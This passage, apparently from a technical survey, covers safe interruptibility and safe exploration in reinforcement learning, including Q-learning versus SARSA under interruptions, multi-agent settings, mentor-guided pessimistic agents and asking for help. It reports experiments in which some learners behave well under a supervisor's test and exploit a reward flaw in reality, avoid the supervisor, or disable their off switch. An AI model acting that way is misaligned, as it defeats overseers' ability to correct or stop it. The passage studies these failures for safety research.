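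$$\varepsilon = \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \theta = 1 - \frac{c'}{\sqrt{n}}$$

with $c$ and $c'$ above 0 and at most 1. To take a particular action, it is enough that the agent ignores the interruption and its random pick lands on that action. Even if someone calls for an interruption on every visit, this happens with probability at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{m}\,(1-\theta) = \frac{c\,c'}{m\,n}$$

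The sum of the action's probabilities over $n$ is infinite, so the agent takes the action infinitely often. With the faster-decaying schedule $\varepsilon = c/n$ and the same $\theta$, the probability would shrink as $1/n^{1.5}$, and the agent might never take it.

The drawback is an unreliable stop button. With $c' = 0.9$, the agent ignores 90% of calls on its first visit to a state, 9% on its hundredth and 0.09% on its millionth. The button therefore fails most often while the agent is least trained. If someone calls for an interruption on each of a million visits, about 1,800 calls fail. Exploration also becomes very slow. With two actions and $c = 0.9$, the expected number of exploratory tries of a given action over those visits falls from about 900 to about 6.

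These failures are necessary only where interruptions would otherwise leave the robot no freedom to explore. If it rains at random on half of the robot's trips, the robot can explore enough on the dry ones and obey every call from the start.

Int-GLIE is the wrong goal for an action the agent should never take. Suppose a supervisor orders the agent in the tampering example to work on every visit. With $c = c' = 0.9$, the agent is still expected to tamper about four times in a million visits through exploration alone. A Q-learner then learns that tampering yields more reward, and tampers on most of the later occasions when an order fails. Masking avoids this because the agent never learns the action's value.

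### Why Q-learning passes and SARSA fails

Q-learning's target does not depend on the agent's next action, so interruptions change which entries it updates and how often, but not the values those entries converge to. With an int-GLIE policy and $\theta$ rising to 1, Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible in the strong sense. In state 1 of the two-state example, it learns a value of 2 for action a and 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 for action b, so it prefers a even if people interrupt it in state 2 almost every time.

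SARSA's target depends on the next action, even when that action is forced. As $\theta$ approaches 1, the next action in state 2 is almost always the forced b, which is worth at most 0.5 × 2 = 1. SARSA's estimate for a in state 1 therefore approaches at most 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, while b is worth at least 1.8. SARSA chooses b in state 1 and fails even the weak standard.

To fix this, the program draws an action $a'$ from the agent's own ε-greedy policy when the agent reaches the next state, and uses $Q(s',a')$ in the update target even if an interruption makes the agent do something else. Orseau and Armstrong call this rule Safe Sarsa and prove that it is safely interruptible under an int-GLIE policy. Expected SARSA can be fixed in the same way, by averaging over the agent's own action probabilities instead of those that include interruptions.

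These proofs for tabular learners assume a finite communicating environment, so they do not cover permanent shutdown, after which the agent could never return to its earlier states. Orseau and Armstrong also construct an agent that meets the weak standard in all deterministic computable environments, but no computer could run it. They leave open whether policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE can be made safely interruptible. Scheduled interruptions may need a different solution, since an agent that knows it will stop at 2 a.m. should prepare for it.

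### Several agents

When several agents learn together, one can learn from another's interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars. When Bob's car is close behind, Adam is afraid to brake, though he still could. Bob's car learns to follow too closely, because it loses less reward from the small penalty for doing so than from the delays.

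With several agents, each agent's best policy depends on the others' policies, so El Mhamdi and colleagues drop the optimality requirement. Their definition, dynamic safe interruptibility, requires infinite exploration under some $\theta$ that rises to 1, and an update that does not depend on $\theta$ given the current tables, state and action.

Q-learners pass if each one sees what all the others do and stores a value for every combination of actions, but fail if each stores values only for its own actions. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if their choices match. If interruptions push the second agent towards 1, the first earns less from choosing 0, and its table cannot show that interruptions are the cause.

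If a signal tells all agents when any of them has been interrupted, they can discard those steps and learn only from the rest. This works because the decision to interrupt depends on the state, not on the action's outcome. Discarding steps by their outcome would bias the tables. For example, if the program deleted every step that ended in a particular state, the agents would learn as if that state were unreachable.

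The exploration schedules need care. For $k$ agents, El Mhamdi and colleagues propose $\varepsilon = c/n^{1/k}$ and $\theta = 1 - c'/n^{1/k}$. In the worst case, all $k$ agents must explore and escape interruption at the same time, which has a probability of

$$\varepsilon^k(1-\theta)^k = \frac{(c\,c')^k}{n^2}$$

Their proof gives this as order $1/n$, but it is order $1/n^2$, which has a finite sum. Replacing the exponent $1/k$ with $1/(2k)$ fixes the problem. Their other schedule, $\varepsilon = c/\log t$ with $\theta = 1 - c'/\log t$, is sound but slow. With $c = c' = 0.9$, around step one million, two agents would explore together without interruption about once in 56,000 steps, and five agents about once in $7 \times 10^{11}$.

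### When the agent's choice is not what happens

Interruptions are one of many ways the action carried out can differ from the one the policy chose. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study a more general model in which the change to the action may depend on the whole policy. The model covers action masks, damaged motors and supervisors who inspect the agent's plans.

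Langlois and Everitt show that a learner's response to such modifications depends on the equation that its estimates satisfy in the limit. Earlier experiments had suggested that off-policy learners ignore modifications and on-policy learners adapt to them, but Langlois and Everitt compare two on-policy versions of SARSA that respond differently. Virtual SARSA, which is the same as Safe Sarsa, draws the next action from the agent's policy and ignores modifications, like Q-learning. Empirical SARSA uses the action that was carried out and takes future modifications into account.

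One of their experiments tests how learners respond to a supervisor. The agent chooses between a simulation and reality, and then completes a task or exploits a flaw in its reward. In the simulation, completing the task gives a reward of 0 and exploiting the flaw gives 1. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3. When the agent enters reality, the supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the episode and the agent receives a reward of −3.

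| Learner | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Reward for this choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Virtual SARSA | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Empirical SARSA | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 3 |

All 100 runs of each learner gave these results. The evolution strategy, which varies whole policies and keeps those with more reward, learned to behave well in the simulation, which let it exploit the flaw in reality. Empirical SARSA avoided the supervisor by staying in the simulation. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual SARSA arguably preferable despite their low reward, because their failures reveal the flaw. But these agents keep trying to exploit it, so safety depends on the supervisor catching every attempt.

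Ignoring modifications has another drawback, because a learner that ignores interruptions may also ignore damage to itself. In a small grid world, Q-learning and Virtual SARSA left their off switch alone, while the other two learners disabled it. In a second grid, a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made the agent's later moves mostly random. Q-learning and Virtual SARSA drank it, and the other two avoided it.

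With Q-learning, the designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing which action to record. For an interruption, the program should record the action the agent carried out. For damage, it should record the action the agent chose, so that the failed moves look like part of the environment. This works only if the modification depends solely on the current state and the policy's choice there, so it fails when a supervisor's modification depends on testing the policy in other states. Q-learning still needs infinitely many visits to every state-action pair, and modifications can prevent these even under ε-greedy exploration.

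### Exploring only where there is a way back

Another approach lets the agent explore freely as long as it can return. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare it to skiing, where people avoid valleys that have no lift back up. Suppose that someone may recall the agent at a random time $T$. An exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if some return policy then brings the agent home with probability at least $\delta$, averaged over the agent's beliefs about the environment:

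$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Pr(\text{the agent gets home from } s_T)\bigr] \ge \delta$$

A way back does not keep an agent safe if the agent cannot identify it. In a version of one of their examples, a room has two exits, one leading home and the other to a pit, and the agent does not know which is which. A safe route exists in either case, but the agent would find it only half the time. Banning certain state-action pairs is not enough either, because the same action can belong to both a safe plan and an unsafe one.

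Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a program can check efficiently. The program finds the best way home under the current beliefs, subtracts a correction for uncertainty, and picks the most informative exploration policy that still meets the limit. It can use R-max or most other exploration bonuses and handled simulated grids of up to 50 by 100 cells.

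The agent gives up any reward that lies beyond a point of no return. In the example of the landing and the basement, staying on the landing is worth 5 and jumping is worth 9 if the basement contains a reward. A robot that must be able to get back never jumps. The stricter condition may also rule out some safe trips. The guarantee depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are about where its actions lead.

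*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes an agent that starts with a set of states known to be safe and gradually enlarges it. The agent uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts unmeasured values from nearby measurements, to help judge which other states are safe. A lemma shows that if the agent can travel between any two of the initial states, it can also travel between any two states in the enlarged set. The enlarged set is therefore communicating, as the GLIE proof requires, even if the whole environment is not.

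### Pessimism and asking a mentor

An agent that assumes the worst about anything new can also avoid dangers that its designers never specified. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that assigns probabilities to many models of the world. It selects models from the most probable down until their total probability exceeds $\beta$, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models.

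Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The agent assigns 94% probability to a model that predicts a reward of 0.9 from a new action, and 6% to a model that predicts a reward of 0 forever. With $\beta = 0.9$, the agent considers only the first model and takes the new action. With $\beta = 0.95$, it considers both models and stays with the familiar action.

A pessimistic agent explores little, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor. At each step, the agent samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its beliefs. It lets the mentor act if the mentor's value under these models exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

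Their safety theorem concerns an event $E$ that has never happened, such as the first act of tampering. One of the agent's models agrees with the real world until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before $E$ can refute this model. As long as the agent takes the model into account, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. The same kind of prediction made AIXI obey a bad policy under the dogmatic prior, but here it keeps the agent from causing $E$ itself.

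If $w_E$ is the prior probability of that model, the chance that the agent is ever the first to cause $E$ is at most $(1-\beta)/w_E$. If $w_E$ is 0.00001, $\beta$ must be 0.9999999 to bring this bound down to 1%. The designer does not have to describe $E$, but a program of limited complexity must be able to recognise it. The protection ends if the mentor causes $E$ even once.

The agent can escape the destruction that Cohen and colleagues proved asymptotically optimal agents face, because it gives up asymptotic optimality. It is guaranteed to match its mentor eventually and may do better, but there is no limit on how long matching the mentor may take, and no guarantee of surpassing it. The method is also intractable except with very simple sets of models.

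*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds for finite runs, answering a question left open by *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). The agent gets one run without resets and can make irreversible mistakes. It asks a mentor for help unless its current state is close enough to an earlier one where the mentor recommended the action it is considering. This requires that advice for one state also works in similar states, as when a doctor treats a 3 mm spot on an X-ray like a 3.1 mm one.

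Both the number of questions and the total shortfall relative to the mentor grow more slowly than the length of the run, $T$. If $d$ numbers describe a state, the bounds grow roughly as $T^{(2d+1)/(2d+2)}$. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions when $d = 1$ and about 530,000 when $d = 10$, or more than one question for every two steps.

An agent can match its mentor and still act suboptimally. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy in which the agent approaches the optimum, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The mentor does the exploring that the agent cannot safely do itself. However, Kosoy's proof assumes finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses about the environment.
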